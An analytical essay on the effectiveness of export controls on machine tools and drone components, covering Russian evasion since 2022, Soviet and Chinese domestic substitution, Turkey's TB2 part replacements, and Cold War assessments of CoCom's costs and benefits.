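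The list describes the problem accurately. Hayes reports that it covered more than 90 percent of the components that investigators sampled from a Kh-69, a North Korean missile and Shahed-type drones. About 40 percent of the Kh-69 parts and more than a quarter of the Shahed parts were in Tier 1. The match is partly circular, since officials chose the codes by looking at similar wreckage. It shows that companies now know which parts to watch, but gives little indication of how often they stop a sale.

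Russia still gets listed items. China has exported $10.3 billion worth of them to Russia since 2022, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. This total is another reason to doubt the broadest machine-tool figures. The Economic Security Council's data imply that about $9.6 billion worth of Chinese-made machines, components and consumables entered Russia in nineteen months. That is almost as much as China's reported exports to Russia of all listed items, including chips, in more than four years.

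When warnings are not enough, governments can ban sales to an entire transit country. The EU has banned sales of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan to stop re-exports to Russia, according to The Insider. The ban also stops honest Kyrgyz factories from buying the machines, and it works only until brokers find another country to ship through. A similar ban on sales to Turkey or China would cost European manufacturers far more.

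### What the controls cost Russia

Export controls can still raise the buyer's costs when goods get around them. In 2025, economists at BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, found that Chinese exporters had raised the prices of export-controlled goods sold to Russia by an average of 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, but had raised the prices of similar goods sold elsewhere by 9 percent. Russia therefore paid a mark-up of about 72 percent (1.87 ÷ 1.09). If the mark-up was the same for machine tools, the Chinese machines that Russia bought for $2.6 billion would have cost other countries about $1.5 billion.

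Like many estimates based on trade data, this one can't separate price increases from a switch to better machines, because customs records list the value and quantity of goods but not the exact model. A Russian factory that used to buy its best machines from Germany and now buys them from China would raise the average price of Chinese machines even if Chinese sellers charged the same as before.

Part of the mark-up presumably covers the extra risk. Each intermediary also takes a fee, and Carnegie observed in 2024 that payments between China and Russia increasingly passed through third parties. It took this as a possible sign that Beijing worried about sanctions on its banks.

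A mark-up matters less on a machine tool than on a disposable part, because the buyer spreads it over everything the machine makes. If a $500,000 machine costs an extra 72 percent, or $360,000, and cuts 5,000 missile parts a year for ten years, the mark-up adds $7.20 to each part. The buyer of a disposable part pays the mark-up again for every weapon. On a $135 drone computer, 72 percent is about $97, which would raise the cost of a $540 drone by 18 percent.

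Evidence on delay is thinner. C4ADS reports that a Russian manufacturer of missile launchers gave Gühring's Moscow subsidiary two contracts in early 2023, with delivery due by 5 June. In December the manufacturer sued for breach of both. The subsidiary had received its last shipment from Turkey in August and then turned to Chinese suppliers. The timing fits a disrupted supply route, but C4ADS could not establish that sanctions were the cause.

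Russian buyers may have lost easy access to the most accurate Chinese machine tools. Charter 97 (2025) quotes Nuriev, a Russian supplier, as saying that buyers could no longer get Chinese machines accurate to 3 or 4 micrometres without a special export licence. Wassenaar members set a similar limit of 3 micrometres for short five-axis mills in 2013. Nuriev's company adapts Chinese machines for the Russian market and may have had commercial reasons to complain. If the account is accurate, China was enforcing roughly this limit more than a year before its new rules on drone parts.

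### Why machines are easier to find than parts

Investigators can learn more from a machine than from a chip, and governments can do more with what they learn.

| | Machine tool in a factory | Small part from a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Serial number | Often only a batch or date code |
| What the maker's records show | Usually the first customer | Usually the distributor |
| Condition when found | Probably still working | Damaged or destroyed |
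| What a government can still stop | Repairs, spare parts and software for that machine | The next order, if it can identify the buyer |

About a third of HUR's published machine records include serial numbers, according to The Defense Post. A manufacturer can use a serial number to identify the original customer and can refuse further service to whoever has the machine now. But the original customer may be an honest factory that sold the machine second-hand.

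Cutting off service works by keeping machines idle. If a machine runs for an average of $u$ months before it needs a part from abroad and then waits $w$ months for it, the machine is idle for a fraction $w/(u+w)$ of the time. A machine that runs for 12 months between breakdowns and waits two weeks for a part is idle 4 percent of the time. If the part has to come through brokers and takes three months, the machine is idle 20 percent of the time. In a plant with 260 machines, that delay would raise the average number idle from about 10 to 52. A factory can keep spares for the most common failures, but it is unlikely to stock a spindle and a controller for every model it owns.

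A steady delay harms a drone factory much less. If its chips also take three months longer to arrive, the factory has to hold three more months of stock, which is parts for roughly 1,800 drones at the rate of about 590 a month that one Russian plant reached in 2024. Once it has built up that stock, production can continue as before.

Recording serial numbers at sale would make at least the onboard computers easier to trace. Many already have one, and each Raspberry Pi, for example, has a unique number stored in its processor. Few dealers record it when they sell a $50 board, however. Requiring them to do so would cost far less than licensing every sale, and investigators could then trace a board from a wrecked robot to a named buyer. But the rule would bind only dealers in countries that adopted it, and investigators still couldn't trace a board past the first shop in any other country.

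## Allowing for domestic substitution

A buyer that cannot get an item abroad, either openly or through brokers, can try to make it at home, which is called domestic substitution. Even if officials caught every smuggler, an export control would stop working once the target country could make an adequate version itself. Critics of controls argue that refusing an item makes the target country develop it sooner.

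### Soviet machine tools

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had the world's largest stock of machine tools, including about a third more metal-cutting machines than the United States. Goble (2021), summarising an article in a Russian military-industry weekly, reports that Soviet firms built nearly all the machine tools Soviet industry needed. Most were simple general-purpose models, and factories had made more than 60 percent of them for years with few design changes. Soviet lathes and drills worked much like Western ones, though Western models were often faster, more precise or longer-lasting.

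The larger gap was in numerical control. The Soviet government started a national programme for numerically controlled machines in 1968. According to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987), these machines still made up only 7 percent of Soviet machine-tool output in 1984, compared with more than 60 percent in the West. The Soviet share had risen from 3 percent in 1978 while total output fell by 15 percent, so production of numerically controlled machines roughly doubled (0.85 × 7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2).

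The comparison with the West may exaggerate the gap. In a RAND study, *The Prospects for Modernizing Soviet Industry*, Popper (1990) noted that a numerically controlled machine could easily cost ten times as much as a traditional one. At that ratio, machines that make up 7 percent of output by number make up about 43 percent by value. If the CIA compared a Soviet count of machines with a Western share of sales, much of the difference came from the mismatched units. But a real gap remained. Most Soviet industrial robots could perform only simple preset motions, and the first Soviet systems that linked several computer-controlled machines appeared about ten years after Western ones.

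The CIA attributed the lag to Soviet management, Western export controls and the difficulty of copying foreign equipment. The government rewarded factory managers for meeting output targets on time, so they preferred long runs of an unchanged design. Customers had to accept whatever the factories made. Factories that needed a specialised machine often built it themselves and had no reason to share the design.

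Popper also blamed economic institutions and argued that a Soviet plant would probably get less out of a given machine than a Western plant. The car industry supports this view. Fiat equipped a huge plant at Tolyatti and helped train its staff, but the Soviet Union renewed its contract with Fiat in 1970 and 1975, apparently because it had not improved much on the technology. Western companies also had trouble with new equipment. Popper cites a General Motors plant with $500 million worth of robots and computers that barely matched the productivity of a traditionally equipped plant run on Toyota's methods.

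Mikhail Gorbachev made machine-building the centre of economic policy after 1985, with large investments and ambitious targets. The CIA's *The Soviet Machine-Building Complex* (1988) judged the drive far behind schedule after nearly two and a half years, with output in 1987 no higher than in 1986. The Soviet Union had a strong incentive to replace Western machines and a government determined to do so, but its factories still did not catch up.

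### China's five-axis machines

China started further behind. In 1996 GAO reported that China had little ability to build machines comparable to those McDonnell Douglas had sold to the Chinese buyer CATIC. Some industry officials told GAO that China would need 5 to 10 years to mass-produce five-axis machines to Western standards.

*That Blur In The Rearview Mirror Is China*, a trade column in American Machinist, describes a June 2006 trip to China that found 13 companies selling five-axis machines and as many as 18 making numerical controllers. Four years earlier, the columnist had found no Chinese maker of this technology in operation. The columnist wanted Washington to loosen its export rules, and the number of sellers does not prove that their machines met Western standards.

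The 2009 assessment by Watts and colleagues provides better evidence. It identified 112 Chinese five-axis models and concluded that China could make mills with positioning accuracy comparable to that of American ones. However, companies had stated both an accuracy and the standard used to measure it for only 23 models. Only eight of those had less than two metres of travel on every axis, and they were accurate to between 8 and 12 µm under the international standard. That was within the American range, but the best American machines were accurate to 3 µm. None of these Chinese mills would have been accurate enough to be controlled under the limits that Wassenaar members adopted in 2013.

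The assessment did not compare Chinese five-axis grinders with others because its researchers lacked the data, though its summary can be read as a judgement that the Chinese grinders were worse.

Foreign companies helped Chinese makers catch up, often by investing in China. Watts and colleagues describe a joint venture between France's Forest-Line and a Beijing aviation research institute to produce five-axis machines. Beijing No. 1 Machine Tool bought the German manufacturer Waldrich-Coburg. Chinese builders could also buy foreign controllers. The Siemens 840D was then the most widely used controller on five-axis machines, both in allied countries and in those that needed an American licence. Soviet builders had struggled for decades to make good electronics, but Chinese companies could use a German controller while they improved their machines' castings, bearings and assembly.

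American export restrictions did little to stop this. Only 12 of the 515 five-axis machines that American companies exported from 2005 to 2007 went to China. American Machinist's *We told you so* (2009) argued that the United States, with 6 percent of world production, no longer had much influence over what China could obtain. This was fair about American controls on their own, but it shows little about what a joint refusal by Germany, Japan and Switzerland would have achieved.

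### How much China now makes for itself

Estimates of the Chinese market in the mid-2020s range widely.

| Type of machine | Domestic share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CNC machines other than five-axis | Over 77 percent in 2025 | CIC |
| Five-axis machines | 59.5 percent in 2025 | CIC |
| "High-end" CNC machines | Under 20 percent | 观研报告网 |

The first two figures come from *China's CNC Machine Tool Industry Report* by CIC, a Shanghai consultancy. The third comes from *中国数控机床行业发展深度研究与投资趋势预测报告（2025-2032年）* (2025), a market forecast by 观研报告网, a Chinese research vendor.

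The estimates can all be right if many five-axis machines are not high-end. Suppose Chinese makers have 20 percent of high-end five-axis sales and 77 percent of the rest. Their overall share would be 59.5 percent if high-end machines made up about 31 percent of sales by value. This split is only an illustration, since neither figure comes with an accuracy limit in micrometres.

People have long used "high-end" loosely. Watts and colleagues quoted a Chinese newspaper report that imports had fallen from 40 percent of the high-end machines sold in China in 2005 to 10 percent. If the report was accurate and defined "high-end" as the recent estimate does, Chinese makers' share of the market would have fallen from about 90 percent in the mid-2000s to less than 20 percent two decades later.

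A ten-year review in a Chinese Academy of Engineering journal, *我国高档数控机床与机器人产业十年发展回顾及展望*, places the industry at the front of the world's second tier but says China can largely meet the strategic needs of its aerospace and car industries on its own. Both can be true, because China's machines can be good enough for its aircraft factories while Germany and Japan still build better ones. In 2025, China also overtook Germany for the first time as the largest exporter of machine tools, according to Industrial Production's *German machine tool industry stabilizes*.

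The domestic share of complete machines can include machines with a foreign controller or spindle, the motor-driven shaft that holds the cutter. Many Chinese machines still have Japanese or German controllers. Huazhong CNC, a Chinese controller maker, is promoting a new system with AI chips, the HNC-10. Its chairman said the system could make decisions as well as an engineer with two to three years of experience, according to All About Industries. That would help a factory short of skilled staff, but it is the company's own claim, and it concerns only judgement. A controller for turbine blades also has to move five axes together to within micrometres.

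The officials' estimate of 5 to 10 years was therefore roughly right for a usable five-axis mill but much too short for the best ones. Nearly 30 years later, foreign makers still had about 40 percent of China's five-axis sales. Some buyers of foreign machines could probably have managed with Chinese ones, so the figure overstates how dependent China would be in a crisis.

### Russia's programme since 2022

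Russia inherited much of the Soviet machine-tool industry but let it decline while imports were easy to get. By 2014 it was importing 90 percent of its machine tools, Goble reports. When the controls tightened in 2022, Russian companies had to rebuild the industry.

The arms maker Kalashnikov has had its own machine-tool division since the 1970s. StateWatch reports that it aimed to build 100 machines in 2022 and 160 in 2023, and Russian media expected about 320 in 2024. These figures are plans and statements from its state-owned parent, Rostec, not audited output. Ukraine's Economic Security Council estimated that Russia imported 22,000 machines in the nineteen months to July 2024, or about 13,900 a year. At that rate, 320 machines would equal 2.3 percent of annual imports.

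Russia also took over a modern foreign plant in February 2024, when Vladimir Putin signed a decree transferring DMG Mori's Ulyanovsk factory to the state. By that September, Russian media were reporting its first CNC machine. In autumn 2025 the plant presented two machines as its own, but StateWatch identifies them as copies of DMG Mori models. The plant already had the building, the designs and many former employees, so its quick restart is weak evidence that Russia could design and equip such a factory from scratch.

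Russian machine-tool factories are mostly not very automated. www1.ru's *Industry on the Handbrake* (2026) describes a survey of 39 companies, carried out with the industry ministry's support. It found that 41 percent relied on manual labour with minimal automation, and the other 59 percent used automated machines that workers partly loaded and controlled by hand.

The funding for substitution also looks small. Small and medium-sized makers of machine tools and robots borrowed just over 3 billion roubles (roughly $40 million) from a state programme in 2025, according to AK&M's *Manufacturers of machine tools and robots raised more than 3 billion rubles* (2026). By the Ukrainian count, Russia was spending about $2.7 billion a year on imported CNC machines in 2023 and 2024. Large state companies have other sources of finance, so the loans are only part of the effort.

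Russian and Ukrainian accounts of the result differ widely. *Управление развитием станкоинструментальной отрасли Российской Федерации* (Шарипов and Брунова, 2025), a Russian academic article, describes the country as regaining its status as a producer of its own means of production. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine said in April 2025 that 98.3 percent of the machine tools Russian companies used were foreign. The Ukrainian figure can hardly cover every machine in Russian factories, because Soviet industry built nearly all of its own and some of those machines are surely still running. It may refer only to new or computer-controlled machines.

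According to another figure in circulation, the domestic share rose from about 13 to 34 percent. For that to happen, Russian output would have had to grow 3.4-fold if imports had stayed the same, or imports would have had to fall by 71 percent if output had stayed the same. Kalashnikov's plans imply similar growth in output, but from a base of 100 machines. The domestic-share figure is of little use without knowing which machines it covers and whether it is based on their number or value.

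### The cameras and engines of the Bayraktar TB2

Turkey is the best-known example of a country replacing withheld drone parts. The Bayraktar TB2, made by the Turkish company Baykar, is an armed fixed-wing drone flown by a crew on the ground. In 2020 it used a Canadian camera, the Wescam MX-15D, to find targets and mark them with a laser for guided bombs. Its engine was the Austrian Rotax 912, a piston engine of about 100 horsepower that also powers many light civilian aircraft.

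| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | Turkey orders a diesel engine for drones from TEI, a Turkish engine maker |
| December 2018 | TEI's engine, the PD170, first flies on another Turkish drone, the Anka |
| October 2019 | Canada suspends new arms export permits for Turkey after its offensive in Syria |
| Spring 2020 | Canada makes an exception for the Wescam cameras |
| 27 September 2020 | War begins between Azerbaijan, which flies TB2s, and Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh |
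| 5 October 2020 | Canada suspends the camera permits |
| Late October 2020 | Rotax's Canadian owner stops engine deliveries to "countries with unclear usage" |
| 6 November 2020 | A TB2 fires a guided weapon with a Turkish camera, Aselsan's CATS |
| 12 April 2021 | Canada cancels 29 permits and says Turkey broke its assurances about use |
| January 2024 | Canada agrees to resume exports after Turkey approves Sweden's entry into NATO |

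CATS, a Turkish stabilised thermal camera with a laser designator, passed its firing test 32 days after Canada suspended the permits. Aselsan, a Turkish defence electronics company, had been working on it for years, and the Canadian decision gave Baykar a pressing reason to adopt it.

Outsiders know much less about how well the camera performed. A firing test shows that it could hold a target and guide a weapon once, but not how far away an operator could recognise a truck or how often the camera failed on a long flight. A camera with half the recognition range would force the drone to fly closer to enemy air defences, which might matter more than whether the weapon hit.

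Baykar did not replace the engine in the same way. The PD170 has about 170 horsepower and is considerably heavier than the Rotax, so it suits larger drones. Baykar put it in the TB3, which first flew in October 2023, while the TB2 kept an engine of around 100 horsepower. Because the Rotax 912 is a common civilian engine, Baykar could have relied on stocks or other sellers for some time. Rotax's owner also acted voluntarily, since Austria did not require a licence for the engine.

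Restrictions by Canada and Rotax's owner did not stop the TB2. Baykar sold the drone to more countries and reported exports of $1.8 billion in 2023, although that total includes its larger drones. Turkey had advantages that a new drone maker would lack, including an established defence electronics company, government contracts and other drones to test the parts on. A state without such companies could not have repeated the 32-day switch.

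### Local production of drone parts in Russia and Ukraine

Smaller drone parts are much easier to make locally than a targeting camera. By 2025 Motor-G, one of several Ukrainian manufacturers, was making about 100,000 FPV motors a month. That was enough for 25,000 four-motor drones, and about 7 percent of the 18 million motors a year that Ukraine's procurement plans required.

In March 2025 another Ukrainian company, Vyriy Drone, delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it described as made entirely of Ukrainian components. The description applies to finished parts such as motors, flight controllers and radios, but the chips on the circuit boards and the magnets in the motors still came from abroad. Most locally made flight controllers also rely on foreign chips, because a workshop can copy a published circuit and load free software but has to buy the processor and motion sensors.

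In Russia, the operators of the Alabuga factory, which builds Shahed-type drones, say they make almost everything themselves. Its director, Timur Shagivaleev, told Russian television in July 2025 that aluminium bars arrived at the plant and workers turned them into engines. In the same month, Reuters reported that another Russian drone maker, Kupol, was importing Chinese engines labelled as refrigeration units. Alabuga also still uses some Chinese engines, The Moscow Times reported, so its own engine production has probably not met its needs.

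Electronics remain the weak point. Russian companies had made only 7 percent of the components that investigators sampled from Russian drones. A government can truthfully say that 90 percent of assembly is done at home even when nearly all the chips are foreign, because the assembly figure doesn't measure where the parts were made.

| Part | What a country at war can do itself | What it still has to import |
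|---|---|---|
| Small electric motor | Cut the steel, wind the coils, assemble | Magnets, often the bearings |
| Flight controller | Design and solder the board | Processor, motion sensors |
| Piston engine | Cast and machine the main parts | Precision bearings, ignition electronics, machine tools |
| Onboard AI computer | Design a board, write software | Processor, memory |

The processor is the hardest part to replace. The Raspberry Pi 4's main chip is made on a 28-nanometre production line, a number that roughly indicates how small the circuits are. Russia's chip plants mass-produce only at 90 nanometres or coarser. A 90-nanometre chip can run a flight controller, but it would be poorly suited to a small, low-power computer that recognises trucks in a video. Russia is therefore years away from making its own computers for autonomous drones. It has had little reason to hurry because it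 can buy cheap boards from China.

### Whether refusal speeds up substitution

A refusal can help a domestic industry by giving it customers. Manufacturers learn by building and repairing their own products. If a maker needs the experience of $N$ machines to become reliable and sells $n$ a year, it takes

$$T = \frac{N}{n}$$

years. Suppose a company needs to build 500 machines and sells 50 a year because most customers prefer imports. It will take ten years. If an export control sends those customers to the domestic company and raises its sales to 125 a year, it will take four.

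The control may be worthwhile even in this example. For four years, the target country's factories have to use worse machines than they otherwise would. After that, the control has little effect, and the controlling countries face a competitor six years earlier than they would have without it. A government worried about a war in the next few years could reasonably accept that trade-off, but one preparing for a rivalry lasting several decades might not.

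A refusal can also slow the domestic industry by depriving it of what it needs to build the substitute. Machine-tool makers need precise grinders for their bearings and screws, as well as controllers, measuring instruments and trained engineers. Without these, extra customers do not help a company much, because it cannot build a good machine. The controls on the Soviet Union covered electronics as well as complete machines. China faced tighter rules on complete five-axis machines than on the controllers and partnerships that helped its companies build their own. The controls therefore gave Chinese makers a reason to compete while leaving them most of what they needed to do it.

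If brokers bring in half of the machines that customers want, an export control denies much less than intended. But the target government may still fund a domestic programme at full speed, because its officials respond to the risk of being cut off as well as to the actual shortage. Announcing a strict control and enforcing it poorly therefore risks losing most of the reduction in supply while still prompting most of the domestic substitution.

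Manufacturers of small drone parts gain experience quickly. A factory that makes 100,000 motors a month passes 500 units in about four hours. Motors also take less experience to make than five-axis mills, so refusing to sell them would probably delay domestic substitution by only months.

### Separating refusal from state policy and ordinary diffusion

When a country starts making an item after being refused it, the refusal may not be the cause. Its government might have paid for the programme anyway, for jobs, exports or military independence. Or its companies might have learned the technology gradually from suppliers, foreign partners and returning engineers, as companies do with most products. These three explanations lead to different expectations.

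| Evidence | If refusal is the main cause | If state policy is | If ordinary diffusion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| When development started | Soon after the refusal | With a government plan or contract | No clear date |
| Which products improved fastest | The refused ones | The ones the state paid for | The ones with the most trade and foreign investment |
| Similar countries that could still buy | Progress more slowly | Progress if they have a similar policy | Progress at a similar rate |
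| After the refusal ends | Buyers return to imports | State buyers stay with domestic products | Buyers choose on price and quality |

The dates in the Turkish case favour state policy as the explanation for domestic substitution. Turkey ordered its drone engine eight years before Rotax's owner stopped deliveries, and Aselsan already had a camera ready for testing. But earlier refusals may have shaped that policy, since Turkey had failed to get armed drones from the United States before it committed to building its own. The events of 2020 appear to have affected Baykar's choice of camera far more than Turkish engineers' ability to build one.

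CoCom's embargo never targeted Taiwan, yet in 2009 Taiwan had about as many makers of five-axis machines as China, though with 64 models to China's 112. Taiwanese makers therefore reached a similar position without an embargo to push them. China's larger market, state ownership and foreign partnerships could plausibly have produced the same result without an embargo, in which case the controls affected the pace at most.

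The 2013 change to the Wassenaar limits is a sharper test of whether refusing exports speeds up substitution, because it freed only the less accurate five-axis mills. If refusal does speed it up, Chinese makers should have gained share faster in the range that remained under control. The recent market estimates suggest the opposite, as Chinese makers have more than half of all five-axis sales but less than a fifth of high-end ones. That could simply be because accurate machines are harder to make. Sales by accuracy class from before and after 2013 would show how fast Chinese makers gained share in each range, which matters more here than their current share.

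Canada's decision to resume exports to Turkey provides another way to test the effect of its earlier refusal. If Baykar goes back to Canadian cameras for customers who can choose freely, the refusal mainly forced it to accept a second-best product for a few years. If those customers keep choosing Aselsan's cameras, the refusal helped a lasting competitor win its first large orders. Baykar's sales by camera type would help show which happened, but analysts would need to separate Turkish military orders from exports, because the Turkish government has reasons to buy from Aselsan whichever camera is better.

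## Judging how much the machine-tool controls achieved

Whether the machine-tool controls worked depends on what they were meant to do. They did not keep precision bearing grinders and propeller mills out of the Soviet Union for good, but it got some of these machines years after it first wanted them, and it often paid extra.

### What would count as success

According to Merton in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1958 that export controls should reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify the harm to the country that imposes them, including any loss of its own military strength. That is a sensible standard for a whole policy, but it is too broad to test directly, so evaluators need narrower measures.

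| Aim | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Whether the buyer ever gets enough of the item | Three smuggled machines may be plenty, and a thousand smuggled motors may be far too few |
| Delay | Years between the date free trade would have supplied the item and the date the buyer had enough | Somebody has to guess the free-trade date |
| Higher cost | The price the buyer pays compared with other customers | The average price also rises if the buyer chooses better models |
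| Lower quality | How well the weapon performs with the inferior part | Designers may have preferred the simpler part anyway |
| Smaller quantity | Weapons built compared with weapons planned | Money and labour limit production too |
| Warning | What officials learn about a rival's plans from its purchases | Buyers who know that officials are watching use brokers |

Intelligence sources estimated that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for the dual-use technology it bought illegally, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a 1987 expert panel report. The controls had raised the price of these goods without keeping them from the Soviet Union, so whether they count as a success depends on which of those results is used as the measure.

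Some of the aims also conflict. A buyer who applies openly for a licence tells officials what it wants, who will use it and sometimes why. If officials refuse nearly every application, the buyer stops applying and officials lose this source of warning.

### The arms industry that nobody can observe

To measure CoCom's effect, an evaluator would have to compare the Soviet arms industry with the one that would have existed under free trade, which nobody can observe. Evaluators also can't compare the years before and after the controls, because the controls ran without a break from 1950 until the Cold War was over.

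In April 1984 the Commerce Department accidentally created something close to an experiment when it freed about half the categories of analytic instruments, such as laboratory measuring equipment, that had needed a licence. Eight months later it put many of them back under control. The National Academies panel commissioned an analysis of the effects that adjusted for exchange rates, prices and industrial output abroad. By the third quarter of 1984, American exports of the instruments were about 7 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. By the third quarter of 1985, they were 12 percent lower than they would have been without the return of licensing. The second effect may be larger because customers had about nine months to react instead of five. These figures measure changes in American exports, so they don't show how much equipment the controls kept from Soviet laboratories.

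The record of violations is biased as well. Suppose Soviet buyers want 1,000 machines. In one case, fear of punishment makes sellers refuse to supply 600, and officials stop 40 of the other 400. In another, sellers refuse none, and officials stop 40 of the 1,000. A historian finds 40 violations either way, though the control stopped 64 percent of the machines in the first case and 4 percent in the second. The record omits both shipments that nobody caught, which makes a control look better than it was, and sales that nobody attempted, which makes it look worse.

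Licence statistics are also hard to interpret. Applications for individual American licences rose by 72 percent between the 1981 and 1985 financial years, from 71,369 to 122,606, faster than high-technology exports. Much of the increase reflected better compliance by small exporters, who had not known that they needed a licence until customs officers began seizing unlicensed shipments. The panel could not tell whether deliberate diversion had fallen.

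### What Soviet ministries asked for

In 1981, a KGB officer code-named Farewell passed Soviet documents to French intelligence, giving Western officials a rare view from the Soviet side. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* describes the documents as a record of how the Soviet Union planned, organised and paid for its collection of Western technology. A 1982 CIA report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), consisted largely of examples, while the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) also included numbers.

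The Soviet Union had two collection programmes. In the first, the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production, gathered requests from defence ministries for documents and single samples that engineers could study or copy. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for them. In the second, the foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services bought equipment, including machining equipment, in larger numbers for production lines.

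Between 1976 and 1980 the first programme fully met more than 3,500 requests, about half the total. In the early 1980s it met roughly a third each year, wholly or in part. The Department of Defense took this as strong evidence that Western export controls, counterintelligence and company security were having an effect. If every outstanding request had a one-in-three chance of being met each year, the average request would take three years.

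The controls may even have become more effective over time. The number of requests rose by about 15 percent a year. If it rose at that rate throughout the decade, the ministries made about twice as many requests in 1981–85 as in the previous five years ($1.15^5 \approx 2$). The number that the programme met each year rose by only about half, so the share it met would have fallen from about 50 percent to about 37 percent. That would fit the tighter controls of those years, though the ministries may simply have asked for items that were harder to get. However, controlled goods made up about 70 percent of the Western items acquired in both periods, and that share should probably have fallen if the tighter controls had been working well.

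Export controls were only part of the reason for any requests that went unmet. Much of the first programme relied on espionage, which export controls do not address. The 1987 panel judged espionage the most valuable channel for the Soviet military. The Soviet figures may also be inflated, because officials had reason to impress their superiors.

The second programme matters most for machine tools, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Department of Defense counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western microelectronics manufacturing equipment that reached the Soviet Union between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. It did not report how many pieces Soviet factories had wanted, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

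The Western technology that the Soviet Union did obtain improved its weapons more than it sped up their development. The department reported that Western documents and samples shortened advanced research projects by up to two years and earlier-stage ones by up to five. Yet the time needed to field a new weapon stayed about the same, because Soviet designers used the help to build more sophisticated weapons. An evaluator who looked only at delay would therefore miss most of what the Soviet Union gained from the technology, as well as what a successful control denied it.

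### Controls, planning and the Soviet lag

Two National Academies panels, in 1987 and 1991, reached similar conclusions. In *Balancing the National Interest*, the 1987 panel considered controls an appropriate response to Soviet efforts to collect Western technology if the allies applied them together. It found that controls slowed a buyer as determined and well financed as the Soviet Union and raised its costs, but "rarely" stopped it completely. The 1991 panel concluded that controls had not prevented the Soviet Union from fielding effective weapons, but had pushed its designers towards less sophisticated methods and made it spend enormous sums on military research. Both panels were well informed and had access to secret intelligence, but the 1987 panel described that intelligence as incomplete and fragmentary.

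In *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom, Michael Mastanduno ties the committee's strength to American leadership and argues that the committee weakened in the 1970s, when the United States was itself requesting many exceptions. This explains why the controls were tighter in some decades than in others, but not how much the tighter controls hurt the Soviet arms industry.

Supporters of the controls can point to the Soviet Union's lasting technological lag. The 1987 panel judged it to be five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that the gap was closing after a decade of intensive Soviet collection of Western technology. Lichenstein (1987), in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, argued that the controls protected the technological advantage of Western weapons. The leaks also support their case. According to the CIA's 1982 report,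 Western equipment had enabled the Soviet Union to build a military microelectronics industry in a short time, and the acquired machines and know-how, if combined, could have met all its military needs for high-quality microelectronics. If the machines that got through were that useful, the ones the controls kept out would probably have been useful too. Merton considers Soviet lobbying against the controls perhaps the best indirect evidence that they hurt the Soviet Union.

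Sceptics reply that Soviet industry would have lagged anyway. Merton reports that in 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet semiconductor makers were eight to nine years behind American ones. The CIA called export controls only "possibly" a cause and put more blame on Soviet production and management. Soviet offices also made poor use of equipment that the West sold them legally. Years after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of design offices were still copying drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. The 1987 panel added that copying Western equipment, much of it already dated, may have preserved or even widened the Soviet lag.

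These explanations are compatible, because a country has to obtain a technology and then put it to use. If it obtains a share $g$ of what it wants and makes good use of a share $a$ of that, it benefits from a share

$$B = a \times g.$$

If Soviet ministries obtained a third of what they wanted and used a fifth of that well, they benefited from about 7 percent of what they wanted. Ending the controls would have raised that share to 20 percent, while fixing Soviet management and keeping the controls would have raised it to 33 percent. The one-fifth figure is a guess, but it is consistent with the photocopier example. Under these assumptions, poor planning contributed more to the lag than the controls did, but the controls still had an effect.

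The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about applying the Soviet record to other countries. Under the same controls, a country that used four-fifths of what it obtained would lose 53 percentage points of benefit instead of 13. The controls would therefore hurt a capable country more at first, but such a country is also more likely to replace the imports, as Chinese makers of five-axis machines later did.

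### What the controls cost Western exporters

A control that succeeds on every military measure may still cost too much. Kuttner made the exporters' case at the end of the Cold War in *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. Kuttner argued that computers, machine tools and telephone equipment were by then widely available from other countries, so refusing an American licence did not stop the buyer and handed the sale to a foreign competitor.

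The 1987 panel surveyed 170 American companies in electronics, aircraft, instruments and machine tools. Of these, 52 percent reported that they had lost sales in the previous year mainly because of export controls, and 38 percent reported that customers had said in that year they would prefer a supplier outside the United States. Companies have an interest in blaming regulation, but some cases are hard to dispute. One company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 laboratory instrument to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument needed a licence because it contained array processors and disk drives that factories in several countries made by the million. Meanwhile, a German competitor sold several similar instruments to the Soviet bloc.

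The panel also commissioned an estimate of the total cost to the American economy in 1985.

| Loss | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales to other non-communist countries | 5.9 |
| Sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Exports refused a licence | 0.5 |
| Profits on sales by foreign subsidiaries | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **9.3** |

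Nearly two-thirds of the loss came from trade with friendly countries, where American companies needed licences and reviews that their competitors often avoided. The estimate compared the American rules with a world in which every CoCom member applied the same ones. It therefore measured the yearly cost to American exporters of having stricter rules than the allies, although Kuttner quotes it as the cost of the system. Much of that cost would disappear if the allies agreed on common rules. According to the National Academies, the 1991 panel similarly found that American industry complained almost entirely about controls that other countries did not share.

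Supporters of the controls had their own estimate, from a 1985 study for the Defense Department. The study examined 79 applications, mostly rejected ones, to export advanced technology directly to the Soviet bloc. It estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years, and cost the United States and its allies $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion in extra defence spending. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* argued more generally that the lost sales were relatively small and that the savings on defence benefited the economy.

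The 1987 panel doubted the estimate. The study assumed that Soviet engineers could have made full use of the technology and that a refusal kept it out of Soviet hands, though Soviet buyers might have found it elsewhere. The Defense Department did not give the panel the underlying data.

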